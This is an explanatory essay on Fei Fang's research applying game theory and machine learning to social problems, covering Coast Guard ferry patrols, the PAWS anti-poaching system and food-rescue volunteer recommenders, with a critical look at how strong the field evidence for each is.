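# Fei Fang's Views on Deploying AI Responsibly for Social Benefit

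## Fei Fang's work and her case for using AI on social problems

Fei Fang is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. She combines machine learning with game theory, the mathematical study of how parties with different aims make decisions that affect one another, and builds tools for organisations such as coast guards, wildlife agencies and food charities. Most of this work is in AI for social good, research that uses or develops AI to address social problems such as poaching, hunger or poor health care.

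Fang earned her first degree in electronic engineering at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In about 2011 she joined Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California, which had already applied game theory at Los Angeles airport and for the US air marshals. Fang (2016) wrote in the acknowledgements to her dissertation, *Towards Addressing Spatio-Temporal Aspects in Security Games*, that Tambe's commitment to real problems "has shaped my philosophy of research". She then held a fellowship at Harvard before moving to Carnegie Mellon, where she had become an associate professor by the time of her January 2024 Ohio State talk, *Game Theory and Machine Learning for Addressing Societal Challenges* (2024).

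In 2021 the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) gave Fang its Computers and Thought Award, a prize for outstanding young scientists in the field. Earlier winners include Daphne Koller, Andrew Ng and Percy Liang (IJCAI, 2021). Fang received the award for her work combining machine learning with game theory to tackle societal challenges, according to *Fang, Sandholm Honored for Significant Contributions to AI* (Aupperlee, 2021).

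### A field without a strict definition

In *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, a survey of 1,176 conference papers from 2008 to 2019, Shi, Wang and Fang (2020) declined to define "AI for social good" and argued for keeping the label loose. They pointed out that neither "AI" nor "social good" has an agreed meaning, and that the obvious tests fail. Requiring social impact would exclude the many projects that have not had any yet, and would include projects whose impact is bad. Requiring a non-profit purpose would exclude companies, which contribute a good deal, and much of the research on transport, which most people would count as social good.

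So they listed eight domains instead: agriculture, education, environmental sustainability, health care, information manipulation, social care and urban planning, public safety, and transport. They admitted that a list will miss some work, but they thought the vagueness might be a strength, since AI itself grew without an agreed definition and a broad scope could attract more researchers.

Classifying projects by topic is sensible for a survey, but the label doesn't show whether a project helped anybody. Shi and colleagues found 18 papers for 2008 and 246 for 2019, and 32% of the 2019 papers were about health care. Research has grown, but researchers have to show project by project whether the public gained from it. Fang's first system to go into use, for the Staten Island Ferry, is a good example of how hard that can be.

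### The Staten Island Ferry patrols

The US Coast Guard has fewer patrol boats on the ferry route between Staten Island and Manhattan than there are ferries. It is concerned about an attack by a small boat full of explosives, like those on the warship USS Cole and the tanker Limburg. Previously, a patrol boat would follow one ferry for its whole journey and leave the others unprotected, according to MIT Technology Review's report on a talk Fang gave at its EmTech conference in 2018. Anyone watching from the shore could see which ferries had no escort.

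Fang's answer uses a Stackelberg security game, a model in which a defender commits to a patrol plan and an attacker observes it, then picks the best target. The plan can be a set of probabilities, which An and Tambe call a mixed strategy in *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG)*. They explain that an attacker can learn through long surveillance how often each target is protected, but cannot know which targets are protected on a given day.

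An invented example shows why the odds matter. One boat can guard either of two ferries. A successful attack is worth 6 to the attacker on the first ferry and 3 on the second, and an attack on a guarded ferry gains nothing. The game is zero-sum, so the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If the boat always guards the first ferry, the attacker goes for the second and gains 3. Choosing which ferry to guard by tossing a fair coin is no better, because the attacker then goes for the first ferry, finds it unguarded half the time, and again gains 3 on average.

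Now suppose the boat guards the first ferry with probability *p* and the second with probability 1 − *p*. Attacking the first is worth 6(1 − *p*), attacking the second is worth 3*p*, and the attacker chooses whichever is larger. The defender does best when the two are equal, at *p* = 2/3, which holds the attacker's expected gain to 2. Randomizing helps here only because the boat guards the more valuable ferry more often.

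Real ferries move, which makes the problem much larger. Fang, Jiang and Tambe (2013), in *Protecting Moving Targets with Multiple Mobile Resources*, let the attacker choose both a ferry and a moment. With one patrol boat, his expected gain from attacking ferry *q* at time *t* is

(1 − *C* · ω(*q*, *t*)) · *U*(*q*, *t*)

where ω is the probability that the boat is within protective range of the ferry at that time, *C* is the chance that a boat in range stops the attack, and *U* is what a successful attack would be worth. Their program looks for the plan that makes the largest of these values, over all ferries and all moments, as small as possible.

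A boat that could be at any of 11 points at each of 16 moments has up to 11<sup>16</sup> possible routes, about 46 quadrillion, which is too many to list. Fang and colleagues instead worked with the probability of each single move from one point at one moment to another point at the next, so they had fewer than 2,000 probabilities to find. The program then builds a patrol by choosing moves at random according to these probabilities.

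They also had to account for attacks between those moments. In one simulated case, a plan that considered attacks only at the listed moments held the attacker's gain to 3.50 at those moments but let it reach 4.99 in between. Within each interval, the attacker's expected gain changes linearly except when a ferry enters or leaves a boat's range, so they only had to check the ends of each linear stretch. A plan built this way reduced the attacker's maximum gain to 3.82.

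All of this assumes a single attacker who plans in advance and does not react to where the boat is that day, and ferries that keep roughly to their timetable. The three took these assumptions from discussions with domain experts. Security officers must also supply the values *U*, and Fang conceded in her early-career paper, *Integrating Learning with Game Theory for Societal Challenges* (2019), that they find it tedious and sometimes hard to give convincing ones, especially for what the attacker wants. Errors in those values can lead to a worse plan. If the attacker in the example above really valued both ferries at 6, the two-thirds plan would give him an expected gain of 4, and the coin toss would have been better.

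### How good is the evidence for the ferry system?

The Coast Guard has used the system since April 2013. Attacks on ferries are far too rare to judge the system by counting them before and after. In *Milind Tambe on game theory in security applications* (2014), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Tambe said that his group could not run controlled experiments with its deployed systems as it could in simulation, and that proof of complete security does not exist. His group instead asked whether an agency was better off than it had been with human schedulers or a simple dice roll.

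The most exact evidence on the ferry patrols comes from an offline test, which uses stored or simulated data and does not affect real operations. Fang and colleagues simulated three ferries and two patrol boats over 30 minutes. They compared their plans with the practice they had observed, which they modelled as both boats escorting one ferry picked at random. Across sets of 20 cases with randomly drawn values, the new plans left the attacker with a significantly lower expected gain. However, the simulated attacker followed the same assumptions used to plan the patrols, so the test shows that the program solves the modelled problem well but cannot show that the model resembles the real problem in New York Harbor.

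On a slide for her course at Carnegie Mellon, in *Common Challenges in AI for Social Good Projects*, Fang (2024) listed evidence from the water: an evaluation by the Coast Guard, a mock attacker, feedback from patrollers and an observation by professional mariners.

In its evaluation, the Coast Guard compared its own old and new patrol schedules. It noted more randomness and a change from "point defense" to "zone defense" (roughly, from guarding one ferry to covering the stretch of water that several ferries use). This shows that the patrols changed in the way the theory recommends.

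A mock attacker is a team that studies the patrols and plans an attack as an enemy would. Of the four items, this is the closest to a test against a thinking opponent, but the slide includes no result. Tambe reported in 2014 that such teams had found greater deterrence under the Coast Guard's game-theoretic schedules. The publication he cited is from 2012, a year before the ferry patrols began, so the finding must concern earlier patrols.

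The patrollers, who used the system, described their routes as more dynamic, with changes of speed and U-turns. The mariners thought Coast Guard patrols had increased, although Fang told her audience in 2018 that the number of boats had stayed the same. The impression of these experienced bystanders deserves some weight, because an attacker watching the harbour might form the same impression and reconsider. But it only concerns how the patrols look and doesn't show how often they would stop someone.

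In the same talk, Fang said that the system "can reduce the likelihood of a successful attack by half". MIT Technology Review gives no method for this figure. There is no series of real attacks to count, so it probably comes from a model, and the 2013 simulations produced a similar result. In their detailed example, an attack at the dock is worth 10 to the attacker. Under the old practice, each ferry has full protection a third of the time, so the attacker can expect to gain 6.67. The new plan reduces that by 43%, to 3.82. Expected gain is different from likelihood of success, so the similarity is only suggestive. Fang's figure is best read as an estimate of what the patrols could do against an attacker who behaves as the model assumes.

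Researchers can get better evidence when the offence is common. Over 21 days of patrols on the Los Angeles metro, Tambe's group compared its game-theoretic schedules with random ones, which officers supplemented with live intelligence. The game-theoretic schedules led to significantly more people being caught travelling without a ticket. This supports the general method with real outcomes, though fare dodging is very different from a suicide boat attack.

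Long use is also some evidence in the software's favour. Tambe took it as a sign that the experts in these agencies must see some value in the software, and Fang's 2024 slide still lists the ferry system as deployed since 2013. But a scheduler can be worth keeping for the labour it saves, even if it stops no attacks. In a trial on the same metro, human planners needed almost a day to produce one schedule for 90 officers.

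### From security to other social problems

A worst-case model suits ferry protection because there is almost no data on attackers, and an attacker who gets one chance will plan it carefully. There is much more data on poaching. Fang noted in her dissertation that rangers in a single Ugandan conservation area can find more than a thousand snares a year. Poachers also spend little time on surveillance before setting each snare, so she stopped assuming that they always pick the best target and began to estimate their behaviour from records of past poaching. This work led to PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security), a tool that predicts poaching risk and helps plan ranger patrols.

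Her later projects have no attacker. By May 2022, the Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue was using her group's work to run more efficiently, according to the lecture abstract *Integrating Machine Learning with Game Theory for Societal Challenges* (Adobe Research, 2022). The charity's volunteers carry surplus food from donors to organisations that distribute it. Mental health support appears in the abstract of her 2025 keynote, *Tackling Societal Challenges with Multi-Agent Systems*. The projects all involve an organisation that has to make decisions around a number of people with their own aims.

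### Her case for the benefits

Fang made her general case for such work mostly in 2018. At EmTech she said that there was "huge potential to develop AI without an immediate commercial benefit", for the good of society as a whole. She also gave examples from colleagues, who were using similar methods to detect illegal mines, curb predatory payday lending and predict crop yields.

In *Why AI for social good is a thing*, a podcast from about the end of that year, Fang told Laskowski that she objected to what she called a stigma, the feeling "that AI only leads to dangerous situations. But that's not the case." She said AI could help government agencies and other organisations "aiming to serve the people" work more efficiently and make better decisions. She was blunter in an interview with Silicon Republic, apparently also from 2018, where she said that some people worry too much about the negative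 impacts of AI and overlook what it can do for society beyond everyday convenience. She hoped her own research would provide counterexamples.

A few good counterexamples would refute the claim that AI *only* does harm. They do much less to support the stronger claim that people worry too much, because that depends on how large the harms are, which no number of well-run patrols or food deliveries can show. Fang's argument also depends on the words "aiming to serve the people", because a patrol planner makes an agency better at whatever it is trying to do, whether or not that serves people.

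The 2020 survey balances the dangers and benefits of AI differently. Shi and colleagues cited DeepNude, an app that produced fake nude images of women, as an example of AI built for outright malicious use. They called such misuse an urgent and complex problem, "equally important" to the use of AI for good, but left it to other authors and discussed only the benefits. The survey is a joint statement by three people, so it does not prove that Fang had changed her mind since 2018. It is also consistent with her earlier statements, since she never denied that AI could be dangerous. It does make the interviews look one-sided, though in them she was answering people who, as she saw it, had heard only about the dangers, whereas the survey was for AI researchers who already wanted to do good with their work.

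## Choosing problems and working with domain partners

In her April 2024 lecture, Fang described a good deal of work that comes before choosing an algorithm. She divided a project into problem formulation, method development, and evaluation and deployment. Formulation starts with immersion, in which researchers learn enough about a domain to understand its problems, constraints and data. They look for "pain points" in current practice, which are steps that rely heavily on human experience, take a huge amount of effort, or are handled ad hoc even though they matter a lot to the outcome. They keep the ones AI could help with and consider the likely benefits, as well as drawbacks such as the need to train staff and harm from misuse.

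Fang told her students to actively contact stakeholders by email, phone or remote meeting, and to include the community the tool would affect. The main contact is usually the domain partner, meaning the agency, charity or other organisation that works on the problem and would use the tool. Researchers then decide whether they need to predict something, group similar cases, recommend actions or generate text and images. They also find out what data the partner has, what data the problem requires and what more they or others could collect. Fang advised asking the domain experts whether there is a sensible way to repair missing or noisy entries.

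### Problems that people already work on

In *Fei Fang*, a 2018 interview with Tara Chklovski, Fang said that a good problem is preferably "something that people are already doing". Rangers were already patrolling against poachers and the Coast Guard was already protecting ferries, but she said they were not good at optimizing the use of their resources.

An existing programme has staff who can act on a recommendation, usually some records, and a current practice that researchers can compare the tool with. Shi and colleagues pointed out that rangers would patrol, and the city of Flint would replace its contaminated water pipes, without any AI. They drew on Kentaro Toyama's argument in *Geek Heresy* that technology amplifies human forces rather than creating them. Toyama's example is social media, which helped political revolutions in countries like Egypt, where local organisation was already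 strong, but not in Saudi Arabia.

The drawback is that this test passes over problems that no organisation works on yet, and some of those may be the most neglected.

### PAWS and the Malaysian jungle

Anti-poaching patrols easily met Fang's test, but her team misunderstood them at first. The first version of PAWS divided a park into squares one kilometre wide and calculated how often rangers should cover each. In *PAWS*, Fang, Nguyen and colleagues (2017) described its first field tests. In Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park, in spring 2014, the software suggested a straight route across a body of water, and the rangers walked round the water. On a four-day patrol in Malaysia that November, a suggested route led north over such difficult slopes that the rangers went northwest instead.

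Fang told Chklovski that talks with domain experts had already raised doubts about the model. Her collaborators then invited the team on a trial patrol, an eight-hour walk through the Malaysian jungle, where the researchers realised that their theoretical models "didn't make enough sense". They also saw how much ridgelines matter, because animals, poachers and rangers all move along them, and this gave them an idea for fixing the model.

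Besides the fault with terrain, the first version could set coverage targets that no patrol schedule could meet. Suppose a park has four squares, with the base camp in one of them, and each patrol can cover the base square and one other. The first version might set targets of 80% for the base square and 20%, 50% and 50% for the others. Those last three targets add up to 120%, but the total cannot exceed 100% because each patrol visits only one of the three squares.

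The team rebuilt the route planning around a virtual "street map". The new software divides the land into pieces 50 metres across, marks points where rangers can easily enter or leave each square, and links them by the easiest path on foot. On gentle slopes, a kilometre of ascent counts as eight extra kilometres on the flat. The software rules out slopes steeper than 30 degrees and adds a penalty for leaving ridgelines and similar features. For patrols of up to 10 km a day, the map reduced about 9,000 pieces of land to 194 points, and every route now started and ended at the camp. The team later added mountaintops as points, because rangers would ignore an instruction to go a short way down the far side and climb back up.

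On a patrol in August 2015, the rangers mostly followed the suggested route. Over 130 km of PAWS patrols, they recorded 0.86 signs of human activity per kilometre, compared with 0.57 on earlier patrols. Fang and colleagues said this was not a fair comparison because the earlier patrols were for a tiger survey. The rangers' comments are more useful. They said the new routes were easier to follow than those from the first trial.

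### How prediction and planning fit together

PAWS combines a predictive model with a prescriptive algorithm that recommends patrol routes. Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020) explained in *AI for Social Impact* that the model uses features of each square, such as slope, animal density and past patrols, to estimate the probability that rangers will find a snare there if they patrol it a given amount. The algorithm uses these estimates to look for the routes with the highest expected number of finds, within the limits on distance and with every patrol returning to its post. A separate module fits the routes to the terrain.

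Prediction alone is not enough because poachers adapt. Fang said in 2018 that if rangers always go where poachers used to go, the poachers will try other places. The planner therefore assigns probabilities to different routes, much as in the ferry patrols.

A later version also takes account of how sure the model is. Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, a paper that Fang did not co-write, scored each square as

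*g* − β · *g* · *v*

where *g* is the predicted chance of finding snares, *v* is the uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets how cautious the plan should be. With β at 1, a square with a 40% chance and an uncertainty of 0.5 scores 0.20. A square with a 30% chance and an uncertainty of 0.1 scores 0.27, so it takes priority.

Xu and colleagues reported that planning this way increased detection of snares by 30% on average. However, that figure comes from the same penalised score that the new planner maximises, not from counting snares in a forest. One drawback of this caution is that it keeps rangers away from the places with the fewest records. The 2017 version of PAWS let planners reserve a share of patrols for unfamiliar ground. On 20 km of such routes, rangers found 1.09 human signs per kilometre, more than on PAWS patrols overall.

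### Field trials of the predictions

In the first trial of the poaching predictions, rangers spent a month patrolling two areas of Queen Elizabeth National Park that the model had marked as hotspots but they had rarely patrolled before. They found three sets of snares, a better result than in 91% of earlier months, according to Perrault and colleagues. Xu and colleagues called the result inconclusive because the trial had no control group.

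*Taking it for a Test Drive* (Gholami, Ford and colleagues, 2017), which Fang co-authored, describes a controlled test in the same part of Uganda. Rangers walked about 452 km across 27 areas in five months and made twelve times as many finds per kilometre where the model predicted more poaching as where it predicted less. Perrault and colleagues gave the duration as eight months and the ratio as ten. *Evaluation of Predictive Models for Wildlife Poaching Activity through Controlled Field Test* (Gholami, Ford and colleagues, 2018) reports two rounds of tests there, which may explain the difference.

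Xu and colleagues then ran trials in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They chose areas that rangers had seldom patrolled, sorted them into three risk groups, and did not tell the rangers which group each area was in. The table shows how many patrolled squares rangers found signs of poaching in.

| Trial | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
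| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 (33%) | 5 of 21 (24%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 (47%) | 7 of 34 (21%) | 1 of 13 (8%) |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 (33%) | 5 of 40 (13%) | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 of 22 (32%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | none |

The order is right every time, but the first Murchison Falls trial is weaker evidence than it seems. Rangers walked about 4 km in each high-risk square and only 1.3 km in each low-risk one, and people who search longer find more. Per kilometre walked, they found poaching in fewer high-risk squares than low-risk ones. That measure understates the model's performance, since a square counts only once however many snares it holds. In Srepok, rangers searched all three groups with similar effort, so those results are the best evidence that the predictions work.

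Srepok's rangers also removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with the usual 200 or 300. This is a before-and-after comparison, like the first Queen Elizabeth trial, and the number of rangers had more than doubled since 2016. The predictions may have helped, but this figure can't measure how much.

All the controlled trials compared places with one another. They tested the predictive model and left open whether PAWS routes beat the rangers' own.

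### What the rangers' records leave out

The predictions are based on rangers' patrol records. A snare they record was certainly there, but when they record none, they may have overlooked one, particularly in Srepok, where they patrol by motorbike. Xu and colleagues therefore trained several versions of the model. For each, they left out the "no snare" records from squares with less than a certain amount of patrolling, but kept every record of a snare.

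Rangers also record nothing in places they never visit. *Comparing Law Enforcement Monitoring Data and Research Data* (Harmsen et al., 2021) describes the patrolled area and the poached area as overlapping to an unknown extent. All observations of poaching come from the overlap.

An uneven spread of records can make a model look more accurate than it is. In a hypothetical park, half the terrain is easy and half is hard. Rangers prefer the easy half, so 80% of the records come from there. The model is wrong 10% of the time on easy terrain and 40% of the time on hard terrain. In every 100 records, it makes 8 errors on the 80 from easy terrain and 8 on the 20 from hard terrain, for a measured error rate of 16%. But because the two halves are the same size, the error rate across the whole park is the average of 10% and 40%, or 25%.

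Fang's slides include a correction that multiplies each record's error by *q*/*p*, where *p* is the share of records from that kind of terrain and *q* is that terrain's share of the park. Easy records get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and hard ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The 8 easy errors now count as 5 and the 8 hard ones as 20, which gives 25 out of 100. Researchers can use the same weights in training, so that mistakes on hard terrain count more.

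Reweighting needs some records from every kind of terrain. In the example, 20 records determine most of the answer, so a few unusual ones could distort it. Reweighting also doesn't correct for overlooked snares, because it treats every record as accurate.

When there are too few finds, Fang suggests in her slides collecting more data, using methods that need less, or reconsidering whether the problem is feasible. *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (Gurumurthy, Yu and colleagues, 2018), which Fang co-authored, used records from the Huang Ni He reserve in northeastern China that had about 30 squares with poaching in an average year and more than 9,000 without. The team asked local experts to fill the gaps. Scoring every square was impractical, so the experts rated groups of similar squares from 1 to 10, which took 90 scores instead of about 75,000.

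The scores helped only a little. F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding poached squares and avoiding false alarms, rose from 0.223 to 0.227, and another measure rose by about 10%. When the experts instead said which ranges of features, such as distance to a river, meant high risk, F1 fell to 0.189. Local knowledge can improve a model, but its effect depends a lot on how researchers ask for it.

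An earlier version without the scores guided two field tests in the reserve. Rangers found 22 snares in two days in October 2017, then only 7 on 34 patrols that winter, a drop they attributed mainly to stricter treatment of poaching in China. The tests had no comparison group, so neither count is strong evidence for or against the model.

### The survey's view of partnership

Shi and colleagues wrote that AI for social good should work with humans, "not in place of humans", partly because the best algorithms of 2020 could barely match the knowledge of doctors, social workers and teachers. That reason weakens as AI improves. The rangers on the Malaysian patrol knew things about the forest that were not in any dataset, which seems a more durable reason to work with humans.

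The survey took a second lesson from an older field, which has studied information technology in development work since the 1990s. People generally resist outside interventions, so a project without local support is unlikely to last. Shi and colleagues praised TAHMO, a network of weather stations that began as an idea from the global north and that Africans now own and run. Incentives matter too. Early work on kidney exchanges focused on matching donors and patients efficiently, but transplant centres preferred to do transplants internally and tended not to list all their patients. Researchers then had to design rules that gave the centres a reason to list everyone.

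The three also criticized their own field. They wrote that a small portion of AI researchers treat partners as "nothing but a mine of data" and disappear once a conference accepts their paper, which makes the partner less willing to work with anyone else. They admitted that all their detailed case studies came from leading North American universities, though some concerned problems in places like Africa. They warned that a field dominated by one culture will at best miss important problems elsewhere.

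PAWS began with American researchers and parks in Uganda and Malaysia. Staff of the Uganda Wildlife Authority co-wrote the 2017 trial paper, so they did more than supply data. Rangers, planners and conservation staff gave the advice that shaped PAWS, but the affected community of nearby villagers, some of whom set snares, is represented in the model mainly by the distance to the nearest village.

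### What partners say

In *Come to us first*, Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 partners from non-profits, international organisations and government agencies about 14 projects. Only two of the projects, a chatbot for farmers and a platform for detecting election misinformation, had been deployed.

The interviewees often found that the goals of funders and technology teams came before their own. One organisation submitted several ideas to a technology company, which chose one that was not the organisation's priority. The grant paid for three months of work, which produced a publication but no working tool. The partners contributed much more than data. When a student team showed a Chilean official a model with over 90% accuracy, the official suspected that it had fitted its training data too closely.

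In both deployed projects, the partner had started the project and had a definite need. This supports Fang's preference for problems that people already work on. But seven interviewees had started their projects, and five of those projects had not reached deployment.

The sample is small, and only 14 of the 50 organisations that Lin and colleagues first contacted responded. They found projects through English-language websites and reports, which probably favours well-funded and successful ones, so the true deployment rate could be even lower. But some projects were still running, and not every partner had expected a finished tool.

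### Does choosing problems that suit AI favour the researcher?

Lin and colleagues warned of the "law of the instrument", the tendency of people with a hammer to go looking for nails. Fang's method is open to this objection because it discards pain points that AI cannot help with. Her backup slides even allow students to start from a technique and look for a problem to apply it to.

Academic incentives push the same way. Perrault and colleagues noted that AI venues would not generally publish a description of a problem, however valuable, without a deployed intervention. Collaboration can also raise new theoretical problems. In the abstract of a 2021 talk, *Leveraging Machine Learning and Game Theory for Wildlife Conservation*, Fang listed new challenges that arose from working with conservation agencies, including patrols that adapt to real-time information. Two years earlier, Xu and colleagues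 had complained that a model of such patrols, which responded to signs such as footprints, used no real-world data and was impractical for large parks.

Fang's statements suggest that she wants researchers to work on problems that existed before they arrived. Rangers had decided to fight poaching long before anyone offered them game theory, so the goal was theirs. She also tells researchers to talk to the people affected and to reconsider the problem if the data are inadequate. In Malaysia, her team changed its mathematics to suit the rangers.

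This is a good answer to the charge that researchers invent problems to suit their tools, but it is less convincing on whether AI is the best use of a partner's time and money. One of the two deployed projects in Lin's study used a simple linear regression because the partner wanted something its users could run without highly trained analysts. In her slides, Fang asks students to consider what an AI tool would cost, but not what the partner could achieve for the same money without one, such as by hiring more rangers.

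## Testing systems in the field and keeping them in use

A partner choosing between an AI tool and more staff needs to know how much the tool would improve on current practice. In their 2020 survey, Shi and colleagues set out three levels of evaluation for AI for social good.

The most basic level of evaluation adds measures that matter to the partner to standard ones such as accuracy and running time. For example, a team that predicted which pupils would drop out of high school checked how well its model did on the pupils it ranked most at risk, because teachers would look at them first. The next level is a field test against current practice. The last level covers effects beyond the target problem, such as poachers turning to other crimes when they lose their income. The survey found that many projects don't reach even the basic level and that "almost none" go further.

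Shi and colleagues argued that a field trial without randomisation is "still much better" than a test on stored data, because researchers have to go into the field to show an improvement on current practice. Some people consider the ideal field test to be a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who or what receives the new system, but Shi and colleagues said such trials are often infeasible. Tests on stored data also miss how people respond. Fang's team did not learn that rangers would walk round some of its PAWS routes until rangers tried to follow them.

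### The steps Fang teaches

In her April 2024 lecture, Fang told students that they must convince stakeholders before any field experiment. She suggested starting with a dry run, a simulation on real data that shows what the tool might achieve. Researchers then explain the tool, which should ideally be simple enough for everyone involved to understand and trust. Next, they run a small pilot to find the tool's main limitations and get feedback, followed by a randomised controlled trial.

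Fang advised measuring impact by listing everyone the tool might affect, including people who never use it, and choosing measures for each group. For long-term use, she recommended providing the tool as a cloud service or building it into software the partner already has.

The order makes sense because each step requires more of the partner than the one before. One weakness is that the researchers design the dry run partly to persuade the partner to agree.

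### Food rescue: predicting claims and timing notifications

412 Food Rescue posts each delivery trip in an app, where a volunteer can claim it. In her January 2024 lecture *AI for Food Rescue*, Fang said her group first tried to predict from about 4,000 past trips which trips volunteers would claim in time.

Accuracy can be misleading in this work because volunteers claim most trips, so a model can score well by nearly always predicting a claim. A better measure is the probability that a model rates a random claimed trip above a random unclaimed one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. One model was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for a combination of several models, but it scored only 0.51 on the better measure, while the combination scored 0.81.

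The group then worked on the timing of notifications. The app notified volunteers within five miles first and everyone else later, and a dispatcher stepped in if nobody claimed the trip. The researchers looked for the waiting times and radius that would minimize notifications and dispatcher interventions while keeping the claim rate above a set level. All their data came from the old scheme, so they assumed that under a new one the same volunteer would still claim each trip and would take just as long to respond after being notified.

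The charity adopted the new timing on 10 February 2020. By 1 March, the claim rate had risen from 84% to 88%, the average time to a claim had fallen from 78 minutes to 43, and the app was sending a fifth fewer notifications. Fang warned on her slide that many other factors might be involved. After 1 March, when the pandemic arrived, the claim rate rose another four points to 92%, although the timing scheme hadn't changed. If outside events can change the rate that much, a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the first rise came from the new timing.

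### How the recommender chooses volunteers

The next tool selected which volunteers to notify about each trip. A neural network used features of the trip and the volunteer to estimate the probability that the volunteer would claim it. The old scheme notified an average of 964 nearby volunteers per trip, so the researchers had the model pick the 964 most likely to claim it. They measured the hit rate, which is the share of trips where the first wave of notifications included the person who eventually claimed the trip.

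On data from past trips, the old scheme had a hit rate of 43.9% and the model had one of 72.7%. But the model almost always sent notifications to the same 446 people, who included 39 of the 50 most active volunteers. Fang warned in her slides that these people would get annoyed and uninstall the app, so the model "might backfire on its very purpose". The hit rate could not account for this risk because the stored data did not include anyone's reaction to the new notifications.

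The team therefore limited each volunteer to six notifications a day. With *p*<sub>ij</sub> as the probability that volunteer *j* claims trip *i*, and *x*<sub>ij</sub> as 1 if the app notifies that volunteer and 0 if not, the program maximises the sum of

*p*<sub>ij</sub> · *x*<sub>ij</sub>

over all trips and volunteers, within the daily limit and a maximum number of notifications per trip.

The limit means that the program has to consider later trips when it chooses whom to notify. Suppose there are two trips in a day, and the app can send one notification per trip and one per volunteer. Ann would claim the morning trip with probability 0.5 and the afternoon trip with probability 0.6. For Ben, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1. If the app notifies Ann in the morning because she is more likely to claim that trip, only Ben is left for the afternoon, and the expected number of claims is 0.5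 + 0.1 = 0.6. Notifying Ben in the morning and Ann in the afternoon raises it to 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0.

The real program has no data on trips later in the day, so it plans with the trips from one, two and three weeks earlier. In the offline test, this version had a hit rate of 64.5%, which was eight points lower than with data on the later trips but still far better than the old scheme.

### The randomised trial

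In May and June 2022, the charity and the researchers ran a randomised controlled trial on all food donations in Greater Pittsburgh. They compared the old scheme with the recommender and with a version of the recommender that added some random choices.

| Scheme | Hit rate | Claim rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby volunteers (old scheme) | 46.8% | 80.7% |
| Recommender | 65.1% | 88.2% |
| Recommender with random choices | 48.9% | 84.4% |

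The recommender's hit rate in the field was almost the same as in the offline test. The claim rate, which matters more to the charity, could be measured only in the field. The share of trips that nobody claimed fell from 19.3% to 11.8%, with a large improvement in the outer suburbs but none downtown.

The evidence for the higher claim rate is good but not overwhelming. If the recommender made no difference, a gap this large would still appear by chance about 5% of the time (*p* = 0.047). The trial tested two new schemes, which makes a chance finding more likely. The hit-rate result (*p* = 0.001) would pass a stricter threshold that allows for this, but the claim-rate result would not. According to the slides, the version with random choices "also worked", but chance could easily explain both of its gains. The three schemes also seem to have drawn on the same pool of volunteers, so some of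 the recommender's extra claims may have come from people who would otherwise have claimed other trips.

Ryan Shi, Fang's former doctoral student and the survey's lead author, reported gains of 44% in the hit rate and 9% in the claim rate in *Scalable, Sustainable, Generalizable, and Responsible AI for Public Sector* (2025). The rates in the lecture work out to gains of 39% and 9%.

The recommender's performance also declined over time. Fang concluded in slides that the model needs regular updates, and the team was moving it to Amazon's cloud service to automate them. But new records only cover how volunteers react to the notifications they actually get. *Bandit Data-Driven Optimization for Crowdsourcing Food Rescue Platforms* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which Fang co-authored, proposes an algorithm that starts from a model trained on old records, then tries actions whose effects are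 uncertain. In simulations, it settled on good choices faster than a standard trial-and-error method.

### Explaining predictions to volunteers

Explanation mattered more for another tool, which predicts whether a trip will be difficult. Volunteers in a user study liked the idea but strongly requested more explanation. One of the team's solutions was to make small changes to a trip's features, see how the prediction changed, and fit a simple model to the results. This identified the ten most influential features, which GPT-4 turned into an explanation in plain English. Because the simple model only approximates the real one, a clear explanation can still be partly wrong. Shi, Zhi and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Predicting and Presenting Task Difficulty for Crowdsourcing Food Rescue Platforms* that the results were "in the process of being adopted".

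### RescueLens

The charity also receives more than 1,800 comments a year from volunteers about problems such as closed pantries and wrong directions. Staff used to read them by hand and kept few formal records. *RescueLens* (Raman, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Fang's group and two of the charity's staff, describes a tool that uses a language model to sort the comments into seven kinds of problem.

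Development began in spring 2024, and the team had a working prototype early that autumn. The team then spent months fitting the tool into the charity's systems, produced a first report on 11 February 2025, and officially launched the tool on 15 May. A program now labels the previous day's comments and stores them in the charity's database, and a bot posts a daily list in Slack, a workplace chat service. Once a month, staff get suggested corrections to volunteers' directions and a ranking of the donors and recipients with the most problems.

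To test the sorting, two people independently labelled 125 comments from 2024 and then resolved their disagreements. The tool found 97.4% of the comments that reported a problem, and 83.3% of the comments it flagged did report one. About 39 of the 125 comments reported a problem, so the tool missed about one and raised seven or eight false alarms. The paper's abstract gives lower figures, 96% and 71%, without explaining the difference. Because staff can discard false alarms, the team deliberately accepted them to avoid missing problems. It also chose a model that cost $15 a year over a slightly more accurate one that cost $250.

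There is much less evidence of practical benefit. After the launch, the researchers interviewed only one person, the coordinator who deals with donors. The coordinator said that staff look at RescueLens every day and that about half of the comments it reports are actionable. Daily use is a good sign, but Raman and colleagues did not measure how much time the tool saved or whether volunteers had fewer problems. Two of the authors rated 30 of the rewritten directions and gave them at least 4.7 out of 5 on average, but this is weak evidence because they were judging their own tool.

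### Why prototypes don't last

Integrating RescueLens took longer than building a prototype, and many projects stop before integration is finished. Shi and colleagues found that very few papers included a field test and even fewer led to routine use. Some tools that were deployed soon fell out of use. The website of a crop marketplace in Uganda stopped updating in March 2018, around the time its paper was published. Instructors used an online forum for discussing lectures for one more semester after publication, then stopped.

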